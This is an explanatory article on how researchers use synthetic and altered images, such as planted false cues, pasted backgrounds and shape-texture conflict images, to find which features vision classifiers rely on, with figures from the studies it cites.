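# Synthetic image tests of which features vision models rely on

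## How an image set can show which features a model uses

Synthetic image tests are experiments in which researchers build or alter pictures to find out which features a computer vision model uses to label them. A feature, or cue, is any property of an image that can help predict the right label. In an ordinary photograph of a cow, the cues include the animal's outline, the texture of its hide, its colour and the grass under it. The cues in a photograph usually point to the same label, so a correct answer does not show which of them the model used. In a synthetic test, researchers change some cues and keep the others, for example by pasting the cow onto sand, and record how the model's answer changes.

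Most of the models in these tests are image classifiers, programs that take a digital picture as a grid of numbers and score each label on a fixed list. The label with the highest score is the classifier's answer. Classifiers learn to link pixels to labels from examples instead of following a rule that someone wrote. Developers run labelled pictures through a network of adjustable numbers, often many millions of them, and after each batch an algorithm shifts the numbers slightly so that the right labels score higher. The developers then measure accuracy, the share of correct answers, on a test set of pictures not used in training. The training and test pictures usually come from one collection, split at random.

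The best-known collection is ImageNet. The version that became standard, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), has 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The photographs came from Flickr and search engines, and paid online workers voted on whether each one showed the category. In the yearly contest on this set, the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, against about 5% for a trained person, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). These figures count an answer as right if the correct label is among the top five guesses. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the validation photographs in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. They also found that a third of the photographs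 showed objects from more than one category.

Most of the experiments use two network designs. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the picture. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge or a bit of fur, in the same way wherever it appears, and later layers combine the responses over larger areas. A vision transformer (ViT), introduced by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide. It turns each patch into a list of numbers, and in every layer each patch can draw on all the others. A CNN is therefore built to favor local patterns, while a ViT has to learn from data how the patches relate in space. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their ViTs needed larger training sets than ImageNet to overtake the best CNNs.

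### Why accuracy hides the rule

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures the stars always stood in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement and fell to guessing once the positions changed, so it had learned where the objects stood. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test set with the same arrangement cannot tell these rules apart, however large it is. (The network was neither a CNN nor a ViT. A CNN, with filters that work alike everywhere, could not have taken the positional route.)

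Photographs have the same problem. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed that a recognition system found cows on alpine pasture but missed or mislabelled them on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green fields and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can then reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

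Suppose half the photographs show cows and half show camels, and the background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 95% of them. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) used the same figure in a simulated version of this problem. A rule that reads only the background is then right on 95% of ordinary photographs. On a balanced set, where each animal appears on grass half the time and on sand half the time, the rule scores 50%, the same as guessing. Within that set, it scores 100% on the pictures whose background matches the animal and 0% on the rest.

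Another rule uses only the animal and scores 95%, whatever the background. A rule that uses both the animal and the background scores 98% on matching backgrounds and 38% on mismatched ones.

| Rule | Ordinary photographs | Balanced set | Background right | Background wrong | Shortcut gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Animal only, with some mistakes | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
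| Mixture of both | 95% | 68% | 98% | 38% | 60 points |

All three models score 95% on ordinary photographs because accuracy there is 0.95 times the accuracy on matching backgrounds plus 0.05 times the accuracy on mismatched ones. Only the 50 mismatched photographs in every 1,000 carry any information about how the models differ. Testing on 10,000 photographs from the same source would give the same three scores.

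The last column gives the shortcut gap, which is accuracy when the misleading cue is right minus accuracy when it is wrong. A large gap means that the cue affects the model's answers. A gap of zero can mean that the model ignores the cue or that it guesses at random, so the gap is meaningful only alongside accuracy. The gap also covers only the cue that the researcher varied, so a model with no gap for backgrounds may still have a large one for colour.

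Cutting out one cow and pasting it onto grass and sand backgrounds keeps the animal the same. Sorting real photographs by background could also measure the gap, but it requires background labels and fails if every cow stands on grass. Even if a few cows stand on sand, they may differ from the others in size, pose or lighting.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) controlled for the marks left by pasting in *Noise or Signal*. They cut objects from ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes and pasted each onto a new background, either from the object's own class or from a random class, so both versions had the same pasted edges. Models trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the random backgrounds. This measure is milder than the shortcut gap because some random backgrounds match the object's class by chance. Medical researchers use a measure closer to the shortcut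 gap. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares how many true cases of disease a model detects when a misleading cue agrees with the training pattern and when it contradicts it.

Vision models still depend on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted ImageNet objects onto backgrounds from less and less related categories and tested 35 models, including CNNs and ViTs. Every model was less accurate on the least related pairings than on the most related, by roughly 9 to 19 points. When they erased the object and filled in the hole, six representative models still chose the missing object's label from a list of 1,000 an average of 13.3% of the time.

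### Shortcuts, intended rules and misalignment

Geirhos and colleagues sorted the rules that a network might learn by where they work. Many rules fail even on the training pictures. Overfitted rules work on the training pictures but fail on new ones of the same kind. Shortcuts work on both but fail when conditions change and their cue no longer goes with the label. The intended rule, which the task's designers wanted the model to learn, still works under the changed conditions. One of their examples is a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and poorly on X-rays from elsewhere. It had learned to identify the hospital from marks on the scan, such as a metal token, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

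By this account, whether a rule is a shortcut depends on what someone wants the model to do, and Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with land birds and water birds. The water behind the birds is a misleading cue if the task is to tell them apart by their bodies, but the model should use it if the task is to sort them by habitat. The survey also separates misleading cues that reflect real correlations, such as water birds spending more time on water, from those introduced by the way people collected the pictures, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of water birds. Better sampling can remove the signature, but even a perfect sample of the world would show most water birds on water.

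Shortcuts have no agreed formal definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, count three in use: a feature that fails when the data change, a feature with no causal link to the label, and a feature that tiny, deliberate changes to the image can disrupt. Grass behind a cow fits the first two well and the third less obviously. They propose a score based on pairs of pictures. A model should give the same answer for the same animal on different backgrounds, and different answers for different animals on the same background. The background-only rule scores 1, and a model that always identifies the animal correctly scores 0. But ordinary mistakes also raise the score. The animal-only rule in the table would score about 0.1 if its errors fell at random, although its shortcut gap is zero. Their definition is so broad that,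 as Li and colleagues prove, any model with accuracy strictly between 0 and 100% has some shortcut. The first of the three definitions is more useful for image tests, because a researcher can change the images and check whether the feature still works.

Researchers in this field often ask whether a model's features are "human-aligned", which can mean either that people use the same cues for the task or that people would approve of using them. The shape of a cow fits both meanings, but the background may fit only the first. People recognise an object faster in its expected setting, as Geirhos and colleagues note, though they depend on context much less than networks do. Someone who wants a system to find stray cattle on beaches would still not approve of it using the background. In medicine, a cue that people don't use can still be acceptable. A pattern in a scan that no radiologist uses might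 be welcome if it predicts disease in new hospitals, because the aim there may be to do better than people. An experiment with human volunteers can establish which cues people use, but whether a cue is acceptable depends on what the system is for.

Misalignment here means that a model follows a rule other than the intended one, although its training score looks right. The term does not imply that the model has wishes or plans. The pattern also occurs outside photograph labelling. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tests models on abstract puzzles in which they must work out the rule behind a few examples. Of the models' correct rules, about 30% were unintended when the puzzles were presented as text, and 27% when they were presented as images.

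### Three designs

Researchers separate cues in three main ways.

- They add a false cue to the training set, such as a colour that goes with the label, and then test the trained model on images where the cue is absent or wrong.
- They make cues conflict in the test images, for instance by giving one animal's outline another animal's skin.
- They remove or weaken a cue in the test images, by blurring fine detail, taking out the colour or blanking the background.

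Conflict tests measure a model's preference, or which cue decides its answer when two disagree, while removal tests measure its reliance, or how much accuracy it loses without a cue. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that preference and reliance can differ, because a cue may decide the answer merely by being more conspicuous in the test image. A standard CNN kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but 28% when they cut the images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up the contours of an object's parts.

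A model's preference between cues does not show its sensitivity, which is how well it recognises a cue shown by itself. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a model that names the shape in 8% of conflicting images and the texture in 2%. This model hardly recognises either cue, but it prefers shape four to one, the same ratio as a model that names the shape in 80% of the images and the texture in 20%.

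A network trained on images with a false cue may still carry information about the intended cue in its internal activity, even if its answers ignore it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a CNN to tell water birds from land birds using pictures in which the background matched the type of bird 95% of the time. The network scored 73.8% on its worst combination of bird and background. When plain grey replaced the backgrounds in the test images, its worst score rose to 93.7%. When the match in training was perfect, the two scores were 38.4% and 94%. The network could recognise the birds, but the backgrounds overrode that information in its answers. Its earlier training on ImageNet, which contains many birds, may have helped it recognise them, but Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results on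 other image sets without that advantage.

A more direct check is to train a simple classifier on the network's internal activity and see whether it can recover the cue, which it can't always do. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), colour and shape predicted the label equally well, but colour could be recovered almost perfectly from a CNN's activity and shape much less accurately. At some layers, shape was harder to recover than from an untrained network. For ViTs, Bersch and colleagues examined pasted objects patch by patch. In some of the images the model got wrong, many patches still indicated the correct object. A method that used the patches to re-rank the model's answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images used to develop it.

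## Training sets with a false cue added on purpose

To find out whether a network will pick up a misleading cue, researchers can put one into its training pictures. They have followed much the same steps since 2017:

1. Choose a task with a clear intended cue, such as the shape of a handwritten digit.
2. Add a second cue to the training pictures, such as a coloured square, so that it matches the label with probability *p*. At *p* = 1 the two cues always agree.
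3. Train the network on the labels as usual, with no hint about which cue is the intended one.
4. Test it on new pictures in which the second cue is missing, random or reversed.

Because the researchers add the second cue themselves, they know how often it is right and can make as many test pictures as they need in which it is wrong.

### From digits to photographs of birds

Most of the early sets start from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey pictures of handwritten digits that even simple networks classify almost perfectly. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced Decoy-MNIST, which adds a grey square, four pixels wide, to a random corner of each picture. In the training pictures, the square's shade was 255 minus 25 times the digit, so a 0 had a white square and a 9 had a nearly black one. In the test pictures, the shade was random. A small network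 that scored 96% on the ordinary MNIST test scored 99.6% on the training pictures with squares and 55% on the test pictures. Guessing would have given 10%, so the network had also learned something about the digits. Ross and colleagues suggest that it did so partly because the squares were not a very simple cue and the digits were not a very complex one.

Other researchers have used the name "Decoy-MNIST" for different sets. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) puts a square in all four corners and reports a fall from 98.7% to 72.5%. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) places a colour patch beside the digit, swaps their positions at random, and gives this difference as the likely reason its results disagree with an earlier study's. Scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

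*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) tested two false cues in a dataset called Shift-MNIST. In one version, the position of a single pixel on the left border identified the digit in the training images, and the test images lacked that pixel. A standard CNN made no errors in training but misclassified 74% of the test images. In the other version, each digit had its own type of background texture in training and a random one in the test. The test error rate was 88%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute these errors to the usual training objective, which does not reward a network for using the digit once another cue is enough. They designed an objective to make a network use all the cues, and in another type of network it reduced errors on the missing-pixel test from 57% to 35%.

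In Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues made the false cue, colour, more reliable in training than the intended one, digit shape. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a network that identified every digit correctly would score only 75%. They coloured each digit red or green, and the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one group of training pictures, 90% in another and 10% in the test. An ordinary network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, where guessing would score 50%. The same kind of network trained on grey digits scored about 73% in both.

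Colour was the more predictive cue in the training data, so a network that relies on it here has fitted that data correctly. Colored MNIST therefore can't show that networks favour colour when both cues are equally predictive. It does test whether a training method can use the difference between the two groups to detect that colour is unreliable. The method Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, which searches for a rule that works equally well in both groups, scored 66.9% in the test.

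Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied the design to photographs. They made their Waterbirds set by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto oceans, lakes and forests from another, with the 95% match between bird and background that Kirichenko and colleagues later used. A CNN trained on the set scored 97.3% on average, with each combination of bird and background weighted by its share of the training set, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations. It had labelled every training picture correctly, including the exceptions. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a water bird on land, few enough for a network to memorise, so perfect training accuracy on the exceptions was not evidence that the network would do well on new birds.

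Sagawa and colleagues split the test pictures of each bird type evenly between land and water, which they could do only because they had made the pictures. They balanced the pictures used for tuning in the same way. Choosing good settings would be harder with only the skewed training data.

### Six factors under separate control

Each of these sets pairs one intended cue with one kind of false cue, and the result might differ for another pair. Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021), in *DiagViB-6*, built a test that covers 30 pairs. Every picture shows one object on a grey background, and a program sets six factors independently:

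- position (nine places)
- hue (six)
- lightness (four levels)
- scale (five sizes)
- shape (the ten digits, in many people's handwriting)
- texture (tiles, wood, carpet, bricks or lava)

The program fills the digit with the texture in two shades of the chosen hue. The network has to predict one factor, such as shape, while another, such as hue, is correlated with it in the training pictures. The other four factors vary freely. Each experiment uses only three values of each factor, so random guessing is right a third of the time.

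Suppose that the shapes are 2, 3 and 4 and the hues are blue, red and green, which makes nine combinations. If every 2 in training is blue and nothing else is, the network can recognise a 2 by its hue alone. Eulig and colleagues call this a shortcut opportunity. If 3s and 4s both come in red and green, hue does not tell them apart, and the network has a chance to learn that shape is what counts. They call this a generalization opportunity. By choosing which combinations to show and how often, they made five kinds of training set:

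- All nine combinations appear equally often, so there is no shortcut opportunity.
- Each shape has its own hue, so only three combinations appear and there is no generalization opportunity.
- One, two or three further combinations join those three.
- One shape has a hue to itself and the other two shapes share two hues, as in the example.
- All nine appear, but the six mismatched ones make up only 5%, 10% or 20% of the pictures.

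In every case but the first, the test pictures show combinations that were absent or rare in training. If each shape has its own hue in training, a network that classifies shapes by hue misclassifies all of these pictures.

For each target factor, Eulig and colleagues report the average accuracy over the five possible false cues and the accuracy with the most damaging cue. They average both numbers over five random choices of the values. The table shows the results for ResNet-18, a small and widely used CNN, with the average first and the worst case in brackets.

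| Factor to name | No false cue | False cue always right | Three combinations added | 5% exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 100% | 100% (99%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Hue | 100% | 74% (0%) | 95% (81%) | 100% (100%) |
| Lightness | 99% | 57% (31%) | 86% (65%) | 93% (85%) |
| Scale | 99% | 33% (0%) | 62% (22%) | 93% (89%) |
| Shape | 100% | 41% (0%) | 76% (28%) | 99% (98%) |
| Texture | 62% | 2% (0%) | 19% (1%) | 39% (35%) |

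Results differed widely between pairs, which the averages don't show. With shape as the target and texture as the false cue, the network named the shape about as well as it did with no false cue. With hue as the false cue, it scored 0%. If a network used one factor as a shortcut for another, it generally did not do the reverse. Networks relied on position over every other factor, and on every other factor over texture.

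This order does not hold for pictures in general. The five textures were hard to tell apart even with no false cue, and Eulig and colleagues say they chose the values arbitrarily. A CNN already trained on ImageNet used position as a shortcut less often.

Eulig and colleagues tested nine models, most of them CNNs, and found that they learned more from rare exceptions than from added combinations. When 5% of the training pictures broke the link between shape and hue, ResNet-18's accuracy on shape rose from 0% to 98%. Adding three combinations helped less, because the network still had to handle combinations it had never seen. The models also failed to apply what they learned about one class to another. Eulig and colleagues compare this to a training set in which school buses are always yellow and other cars come in every other colour. A network could learn from the cars that colour does not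 matter, and then recognise a red bus. In the corresponding experiment, seeing two shapes in the same hues barely helped the models recognise the third. Of the six target factors, lightness was the only one on which all the models improved, by 15 to 32 points on average, and the gain varied widely between runs.

Exceptions to the false cue also make up 5% of the Waterbirds training set, but they help much less than in DiagViB-6. One reason may be that there are fewer of them, about 240 compared with about 2,200 in a DiagViB-6 training set. Another may be that birds are harder to recognise than digits.

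### A worked example with clothes

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) used the same basic design to make cFMNIST. They took small grey pictures of clothes, shoes and bags from Fashion-MNIST, resized and rotated each item, and pasted it at a random spot on a small colour photograph. The network has to assign the item to one of ten classes. The false cue is a coloured square in the top left corner, the subject of the background photograph, or a tint over the whole picture. In training, the cue matches the item's class with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. The two test sets have 5,000 pictures each. In one, the cue matches as often as in training, and in the other it matches with probability 0.1.

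Suppose trousers go with a red square and each of the other nine classes has its own colour. If every square instead gets a random colour, one pair of trousers in ten has a red square. So do one in ten shirts and shoes, which means a red square doesn't help identify the item. With ten classes, random colouring therefore gives a match rate of 0.1. At a rate of 0, the colour would still be informative, because a red square would rule out trousers.

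A network that looks only at the square scores 95% on the first test set when *p* = 0.95, and 10% on the random one. Now take a network that uses both cues and scores 98% when the square is right and 78% when it is wrong. It scores 97% on the first set (0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 78) and 80% on the random set (0.1 × 98 + 0.9 × 78). The drop between the two sets follows a simple formula:

drop = (*p* − 0.1) × shortcut gap

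The second network has a shortcut gap of 20 points and a drop of 17. A network with the same gap trained at *p* = 0.5 would have a drop of 8 points, so drops at different values of *p* are comparable only after each is divided by *p* − 0.1.

The two test sets differ only in how often the cue matches, so a clear drop in accuracy shows that the cue affects the network's answers. The network may still have learned what trousers look like, with the square overriding that knowledge. The drop also does not show that the network would follow a square over an item's shape if both had been equally reliable in training.

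Dembinsky and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. As expected, its accuracy rose with *p* on the first test set and fell on the random one, most of all for squares and tints. They then tested the network on pictures that showed only the item or only the false cue. For squares, it scored higher on the cue alone than on the item alone, even at *p* = 0.5. For backgrounds and tints, it mostly did better on the item at *p* = 0.5 and increasingly better on the cue at high values of *p*. These tests measure the network's sensitivity to the item and the cue separately, not its preference between them.

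### Comparing network designs

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, used a planted cue to compare CNNs, ViTs and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that treat a picture as a list of pixels. They added a white square, four pixels wide, to the training pictures of four collections: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, house numbers and small photographs of objects. The square's position always indicated the class. All three designs were almost perfect on test pictures with the square and much worse on pictures without it. ViTs lost the most accuracy and CNNs the least. All three relied on the square more when trained for longer or with higher learning rates, which mean larger adjustments at each step of training.

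The order may be specific to this cue, which indicates the class only by its position. CNNs can learn to use position, as the results on Shift-MNIST and DiagViB-6 show, but their filters respond to a white square in the same way wherever it is. A square that indicated the class by its colour might produce a different order. Removing the square also leaves images unlike any in the training set, so part of the loss could come from their unfamiliarity. A test with squares in random positions would avoid that.

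*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) gives each of 100 ImageNet classes its own tint in training, as a false cue, and tests on untinted photographs. A vision transformer that processes only selected parts of a picture was more accurate on the untinted photographs than a standard one, especially when it could process more parts.

### Checking explanation methods against a known answer

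Researchers can also use planted cues to test methods meant to show, usually with a heat map, which parts of a picture a network relied on. For an ordinary photograph, nobody knows which parts those are. With a planted cue, researchers know its location and can measure how much it affects the network's answers, so they can check whether a method finds it.

Ross and colleagues made Decoy-MNIST for this purpose. They tried two methods. Input gradients measure how much the network's output would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. LIME hides chunks of the picture and fits a simple formula to the changes in the answer. When the network read a 7 as a 3, both methods pointed to the grey square in the corner. Ross and colleagues then used the gradients to correct the network. In simplified form, they trained it to minimise

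error on the labels + λ × (sum of squared gradients inside the square)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Test accuracy returned to the level of the same network on ordinary MNIST. It also recovered when they did not mark the squares but trained a second network to avoid whichever pixels had mattered most to the first.

In that experiment a better-looking explanation went with better behaviour. But Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, point out that imperceptible changes to the irrelevant pixels can change the gradients drastically. A network can therefore have small gradients on the training pictures and still use the square. The paper's method instead penalises the largest gradient among many slight variations of each picture. In experiments that included Decoy-MNIST, networks trained this way made 20% fewer test errors than those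 trained with the best earlier methods.

Dembinsky and colleagues tested the link directly on cFMNIST. They call an explanation plausible if the heat map falls on the clothing, where a person would expect it, and faithful if the highlighted pixels are the ones that really change the network's answer. Two of their training methods worked on the heat map, by penalising any part of it outside the item or by matching it to the item's outline. These raised the share of the heat map on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on the random test set by at most 1.6 points. Another method left the heat map alone and gave the network extra training pictures of the item on a plain background. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average and made the network rely more on the item, with smaller gains in plausibility. (For each method, Dembinsky and colleagues report the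 strength that scored best on the random test set, so the accuracy gains are on the generous side.)

A plausible explanation was therefore poor evidence that the network had changed its rule. Faithfulness didn't show whether the rule had changed either, because an untreated network's heat maps could be highly faithful when they highlighted the coloured square it was using. When the plain-background pictures reduced the use of backgrounds at *p* = 0.95, all six explanation methods in the study became less faithful. The plain-background pictures helped little against tints, since cutting out the clothing does not remove a tint that covers it.

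Heat maps can't easily express a cue such as overall brightness, which has no specific location in the image. Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, tested a method that describes cues in words. It finds a pattern in the network's internal activity that corresponds to a word such as "red", then calculates how much the answer would change if that pattern grew stronger. They tested it on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. They trained the model further on pictures of simple objects, varying how closely a colour, shape or other feature was associated with the label, then compared the method's scores with the measured effect of changing the feature. The two agreed fairly well for six of the eight pairs of features. The method failed on the other two, top versus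 bottom and left versus right, which heat maps handle well.

In a harder test, one feature was negatively correlated with the label in training but positively correlated with it in the pictures used for the explanation. The method got the direction of this feature's effect right in 92% of cases. A simpler method that only compares the model's answers with the content of the pictures was right in 18%, well below chance, because its results reflected the correlation in those pictures. Someone who checks a hospital's model using only that hospital's scans could make the same mistake.

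### Whether planted cues are too easy

A critic can object that a cue added by hand may be easier to extract than any cue in real photographs. A white square is always equally bright, never hidden and often a perfect predictor of the label, while the grass behind a cow varies in colour, lighting and extent, so a network that relies on the square might still ignore the grass.

Some measurements support the objection. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) reports that a classifier trained on Waterbirds to name the background made fewer errors than one trained to name the type of bird, so the false cue was easier even with real photographs. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swapped the roles of the cues in Colored MNIST, making colour reliable and the digit unreliable. In theory the two versions are the same problem, but Arjovsky and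 colleagues' method failed more visibly when colour was the reliable cue. The result therefore depends on how easily a network extracts each cue, as well as on how often the cue is right.

Dembinsky and colleagues modelled their cues on known faults in medical images. The square stands for markers and borders in photographs of skin lesions, and the tint stands for colour differences between hospitals or scanners. They accept that the set is still simpler than real data. Eulig and colleagues grant that success on DiagViB-6 does not prove that a model will generalise to real photographs, but they consider the test necessary. They argue that people can name an object's shape whatever its colour, and that a good vision model should too.

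The design of DiagViB-6 also answers part of the objection. It measures how well a network learns each factor without a false cue, and it tests every pair of factors in both directions, so an easy cue like position is the target in some tests and the false cue in others. The claim that the test is necessary holds if the aim is a model that no shortcut can mislead, but it is weaker for a model with one job. A skin-lesion classifier that would be misled by a bright square may work well in clinics whose photographs contain nothing so obvious. A classifier that ignores the square may still use a fainter cue that the test did not include.

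## Images whose shape and texture disagree

Every photograph of an object already contains a shape and a texture, so researchers can make these two cues conflict in test images without adding anything to the training data.

Before 2018, many researchers expected CNNs to rely more on shape than on texture. The usual account was that early layers respond to edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers combine the parts into a car. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, call this the shape hypothesis. It had some support from visualisations of the later layers, which often highlighted object parts, and from one experiment, which found that networks, like children, rely more on shape than on colour when they classify objects.

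Other findings did not fit the account well. CNNs could still classify pictures after researchers had scrambled their overall layout, and they did poorly on sketches, which keep the shape but lose the texture. BagNets are a family of CNNs that can use only small patches of a picture, not the relations between distant parts. With patches nine pixels wide, a BagNet had the right ImageNet label among its top five guesses 70% of the time, against 93% for a standard network. A network could therefore do surprisingly well on ImageNet without learning the shapes of whole objects.

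### A cat with elephant skin

To test whether networks rely more on shape or texture, Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures. Both sets covered 16 everyday categories: five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six household objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). For an animal, the texture was usually a close-up of its skin or fur. A bottle has no such surface, so its texture was a picture of many bottles side by side. The researchers replaced any picture that one of the study's four networks misclassified, because they couldn't measure a network's preference for elephant skin if the network couldn't recognise that texture by itself.

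They then combined the pictures by style transfer, a method that changes the pixels of an image step by step to reduce

α × (difference in content from the object picture) + β × (difference in style from the texture picture)

where α and β set the balance between the two. A trained CNN supplies both measurements. The content term compares the CNN's responses place by place, which preserves the layout of the contours. The style term compares how strongly each pair of filters responds together over the whole picture. For filters *i* and *j*, this is the sum of *F*(*i*, *k*) × *F*(*j*, *k*) over all places *k*, where *F*(*i*, *k*) is the response of filter *i* at place *k*. The sum discards where each response occurred, so what remains describes the texture and not the layout. The texture spreads over the whole image, including the white background.

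The 160 objects and 48 textures allow 7,680 combinations. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of them, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. In 80 of these images, the two categories were the same (a bicycle with bicycle texture, for example). The other 1,200 had conflicting categories and counted towards the score.

Ten people each viewed all 1,280 images in a darkened booth. In each trial, they saw a small square for 300 milliseconds, the image for 200, and a patch of random noise for another 200. (The paper's main text gives 300 milliseconds for the image, but the total duration in its appendix fits 200.) The noise limits further processing in the brain, which makes the comparison with a CNN fairer because a CNN passes each image through its layers only once. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions did not mention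 shape or texture and stated that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks scored ImageNet's 1,000 labels as usual, and Geirhos and colleagues converted those scores to the same 16 categories.

The result is a score called shape bias:

shape bias = correct shape answers ÷ (correct shape answers + correct texture answers)

Suppose a network names the shape in 160 of the 1,200 images, the texture in 560 and something else in 480. Its shape bias is 160 ÷ 720, or 22%, because the 480 other answers are excluded. Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise, and Kim and colleagues have since criticised both the images and the ratio, partly for this reason.

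People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks, all CNNs that had learned from ImageNet, were far below:

- AlexNet: 42.9%
- GoogLeNet: 31.2%
- ResNet-50: 22.1%
- VGG-16: 17.2%

CNNs that were deeper, wider or more compact than these four also favoured texture, as did one trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues had first tried images with only one cue. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and even worse on line drawings of edges, but this could have been because neither looks like anything in ImageNet. Style transfer keeps the images closer to photographs, so the conclusion is based mainly on the conflict test.

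In one control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told ten other people to ignore the texture and name the shape, and the answers were almost the same as with neutral instructions. In a second, they told another ten to name the texture, but these people still often named the shape, so the preference for shape in these images was hard for people to override even when they tried. In a further control, the researchers cut each texture to an object's silhouette instead of using style transfer. People again favoured shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker, so the size of the gap between people and networks depended on how the researchers made shape and texture conflict.

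### Stylized-ImageNet

If CNNs rely on texture because it is enough to classify ImageNet images, training them on images whose texture is useless should make them rely on it less. Geirhos and colleagues built such a training set, Stylized-ImageNet, by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur keeps its outline but may have the brushwork of a seascape. They used a different, faster style transfer method than for the test images, so that a network could not do well on the test merely by adapting to one technique.

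Stylized-ImageNet was much harder than ImageNet to classify from small patches. The BagNet with nine-pixel patches had a top-five accuracy of 70% on ImageNet, but only 10% when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet. A standard ResNet-50 reached 79% on Stylized-ImageNet. Its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% for the same network trained on ordinary photographs. A CNN's preference for texture therefore depends heavily on its training data and is not fixed by its design.

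A network trained on painted images classified photographs fairly well, but one trained on photographs did poorly on painted images. A ResNet-50 trained only on the painted images in Stylized-ImageNet had the right label among its top five predictions for 83% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 trained only on photographs did so for 16% of the painted images.

The change also had practical effects, though they depended on the mix of training pictures:

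| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy, one guess | Object detection score | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Painted pictures | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

(Object detection means finding objects and drawing boxes around them. For the last column, lower is better.)

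Geirhos and colleagues attribute the gains to the use of shape, which noise, rain or snow disturbs less than texture. The table only partly supports this. The network trained on painted pictures alone had a high shape bias of 81%, but it did slightly worse than the standard network on the corrupted images overall. It did better with noise and snow but much worse with some kinds of blur and with JPEG compression. The best results came from training on both sets, so greater variety in the training pictures may explain some of the gain.

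### Comparing errors image by image

A model could prefer shape as often as people do and still get different pictures wrong. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, therefore compared people and models image by image. Their benchmark, model-vs-human, has 17 sets of altered pictures in the same 16 categories. Five of the sets are sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, painted pictures and the cue-conflict images. The other twelve each apply a change such as noise, blur, low contrast, false colours or rotation, most at several strengths. The researchers tested 52 models and 90 people, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds and completed 85,120 trials in total.

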